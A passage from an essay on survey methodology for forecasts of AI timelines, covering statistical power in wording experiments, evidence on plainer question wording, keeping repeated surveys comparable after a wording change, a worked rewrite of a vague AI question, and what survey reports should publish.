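In a panel of LEAP's size, each version could go to about 170 experts and 700 members of the public. With shares near 50%, the formula gives 17 percentage points as the smallest change in the gap between the two groups that the survey could reliably detect. The survey would probably miss the effect of an explanation that cut the gap from 20 points to 10. An estimated change of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about 12 points.

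These figures assume that everyone answers independently, that nobody drops out and that the researchers don't weight the answers. Weighting would make the public's estimates less precise, but this matters little because most of the uncertainty comes from the experts. With 170 experts per version, even surveying the entire adult population would only lower the smallest detectable change to 15 points.

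Adding experts would help much more. The experiment could have detected a change of about 10 points if it had split the 1,714 researchers who forecast HLMI for AI Impacts in 2023 between the two versions, alongside LEAP's public sample.

Researchers can also adjust for panel members' earlier answers to a similar question. If those answers correlate at 0.6 with the new ones, the smallest change they can detect with a panel of LEAP's size falls from 17 points to about 14. They can also repeat the experiment on several questions and average the results, as long as they choose the questions in advance.

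For forecasts given as years, the formula uses the variance of the answers, σ², instead of p(1 − p). With a sample the size of LEAP's, the smallest detectable change in the gap between average dates is about a third of a standard deviation, or five years if the standard deviation is 15 years. A few answers such as "the year 3000" can make the smallest detectable change far larger, which is one reason to analyse the share of respondents who expect the milestone by a certain date.

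### Judging which version is better

A crossed design shows whether wording matters, but not which version to use. Respondents' own ratings can be a misleading guide to that choice. In *Eliciting Stock Market Expectations*, Chin and Bruine de Bruin (2018) compared a question from a large US survey with a plainer version. The original asked about the chance that "mutual fund shares invested in blue chip stocks" would be worth more in a year, and its wording scored above the level of a high-school graduate on a standard readability formula. The plainer version asked about the chance that "the stock market" would be higher and needed only about a fourth-grade reading level.

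In the first experiment, 1,516 people, mostly over 50, rated the plainer version as clearer, and the share who skipped the question fell from 10.5% to 4.3%. The average forecast hardly changed, but only 40.3% felt sure of their answer, compared with 45.8% for the original. Part of this fall may have come from people who would have skipped the original. If they were all unsure, that alone would have lowered the figure to about 43%.

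In the second experiment, 2,831 people estimated the chance that markets would rise 5% within a month. The plainer wording again seemed clearer, but it made forecasts worse. The average forecast was 29.1% with the plainer wording and 25.1% with the original. Markets had risen that much in only 14.3% of the monthly periods in the previous year, and they did so after the survey for only 0.2% of respondents.

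That doesn't show that the original captured people's beliefs better. Both averages were far too high, and one month's share prices are a poor test of a question's quality. The two versions differed in precision as well as difficulty, since "the stock market" is vaguer than a named kind of fund. Chin and Bruine de Bruin cite earlier work in which asking about "prices in general" instead of "inflation" led some people to think about their own shopping, and those people gave higher forecasts. Replacing "high-level machine intelligence" with "smart machines" could likewise lead some people to think about something else and change their forecasts.

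Respondents can also answer consistently over time while misunderstanding the question. When Conrad and Schober's interviewers repeated the same questions without explanations, respondents kept 89% of their answers, but only 57% of the purchases they listed fitted the official definitions, the same share as in the first interview.

The best way to compare versions of a question about AI timelines is with tests that don't require knowing the future. With the better version, more people should judge example cases correctly, and fewer should give a strict milestone an earlier date than a looser one. Their probabilities should add up, and their written reasons should concern the right event. Accuracy on questions that resolve within months is a useful extra check if there are many of them on different subjects. If one version does better on comprehension and the other gets more replies, the designers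 have to decide which matters more for their purpose and state their choice.

### Changing the wording of a repeated survey

A survey that runs for years will eventually need new wording, and the effect of that wording can be mistaken for a real trend. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau broadened its question about firms' use of AI from producing goods or services to any business function, such as marketing or accounts. About 10% of firms reported using AI before the change and 18% after it. Few firms could have adopted AI in the weeks between, so most of the increase must come from the new wording. Plotting both figures as a single series would overstate the growth in AI use.

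When organisers change a question, they can keep the series usable by asking a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one for at least one round. The difference between the two results links the old series to the new one. If 5,000 firms answered each version and the shares were 10% and 18%, the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.4 percentage points for a simple random sample.

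One overlapping round doesn't show how to convert older figures. If 5% of firms had said yes to the old question in some earlier year, adding the 8-point difference gives 13% on the new definition, while multiplying by 1.8 gives 9%. A second overlapping round, after the shares have changed, would help show which method fits better. Until then, plotting two separate lines with a visible break is more honest.

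The meaning of a timeline question can also change between survey rounds, even if its wording stays the same. Zhang and Dafoe's definition of HLMI covers tasks that are economically relevant "today", which meant 2018 when they wrote it and would mean 2026 if someone reused it now. "Within 10 years" refers to a later date in each round, so a person who always expects the milestone in 2040 will give it a higher probability each time. A fixed deadline such as "by 2040" avoids this, but it eventually passes. A long-running survey can use both kinds of deadline and replace the calendar years on a published schedule.

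Figures shown with a question also need updating, as LEAP's 2% baseline for work hours did. Organisers can keep giving a small random group a version without any figure, to separate the effect of a new figure from a change of opinion.

### Rewriting a poor question

Suppose a pollster plans to ask, "When will AI be as smart as a human?" The choices are "in the next 5 years", "in 5 to 10 years", "in 10 to 20 years" and "in more than 20 years".

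"Smart" could mean passing exams or having common sense, and "a human" could mean a child or a Nobel prizewinner. The question has no option for respondents who think AI will never be as smart as a human, or for those who have no idea. Respondents who think AI is already this smart have to choose a future date.

The pollster first has to decide what the forecast is for. If the aim is to learn when people expect AI to compete for office jobs, the survey could use these questions instead:

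1. "Think of three office jobs: a bookkeeper, a travel agent, and someone who answers customers' emails. Could any one computer program available today do a full week's work in all three jobs, without a person's help, as well as a typical experienced employee?" (Yes, no, don't know.)
2. "What is the percent chance that a program will exist that can do this for less than it costs to employ people? Count it even if hardly any companies use it." (One box each for the end of 2030, 2040 and 2060, and a "don't know" option.)
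3. "What is the percent chance that no such program will ever exist?"
4. "Suppose that in 2035 a program can do all three jobs this well and this cheaply, but almost no company uses it. Has the event in these questions happened?" (Yes, no, don't know.)
5. "Before this survey, did you have a precise idea of when this might happen, a rough idea, or no idea?"

The first question asks respondents about most of the definition and records what they think AI can do now. The second adds the remaining conditions. The third lets doubters give a chance for "never" and allows a simple check, because the chances for "by 2060" and "never" can't add up to more than 100%. The fourth tests comprehension after the forecast, and the fifth separates existing expectations from new ones.

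For a crossed experiment, the short version would describe the same event in one sentence: "What is the percent chance that a computer program will exist by the end of 2040 that can do the work of a bookkeeper, a travel agent and someone who answers customers' emails, without help, as well as a typical experienced employee and for less money?" The other dates and the last three questions would stay the same. After about 15 cognitive interviews with each group, each version would go to a random half of the public and a random half of the experts.

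The new questions no longer measure when people expect AI to match humans at everything, and newspapers may find results about three office jobs less interesting. "A typical experienced employee" is still open to interpretation, so the pollster should write fuller rules for deciding whether the event has happened and check that these rules are consistent with the short text.

### What to publish

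A reader should be able to reconstruct what each person saw and how their answer became part of the headline figure. A survey report should therefore include:

- The full questionnaire as it appeared on the screen, including the order of questions, answer options, examples and links. For any displayed figure, it should give the source and date. Zhang and Dafoe's pilot shows why, since the printed definition doesn't match their description of it.
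- How the organisers recruited and paid each group, the dates of the survey, and the results with and without weighting.
- For each version and each group, how many people started, finished, skipped the question, said "don't know", said "never" or failed a check, and how the analysis treated them.
- The spread of answers as well as the median, and any curve or formula that turned probabilities into a date.
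- The size of each wording effect with its confidence interval, including effects close to zero. For a crossed design, this means the effect in each group and the change in the gap.
- Results of pretests and comprehension checks, including questions the organisers dropped and why.
- Every change of wording since the last round, with results from any overlap between the old and new versions.
- Anonymous individual answers and the code for the analysis, so that others can try a different treatment of "don't know" or a different curve.
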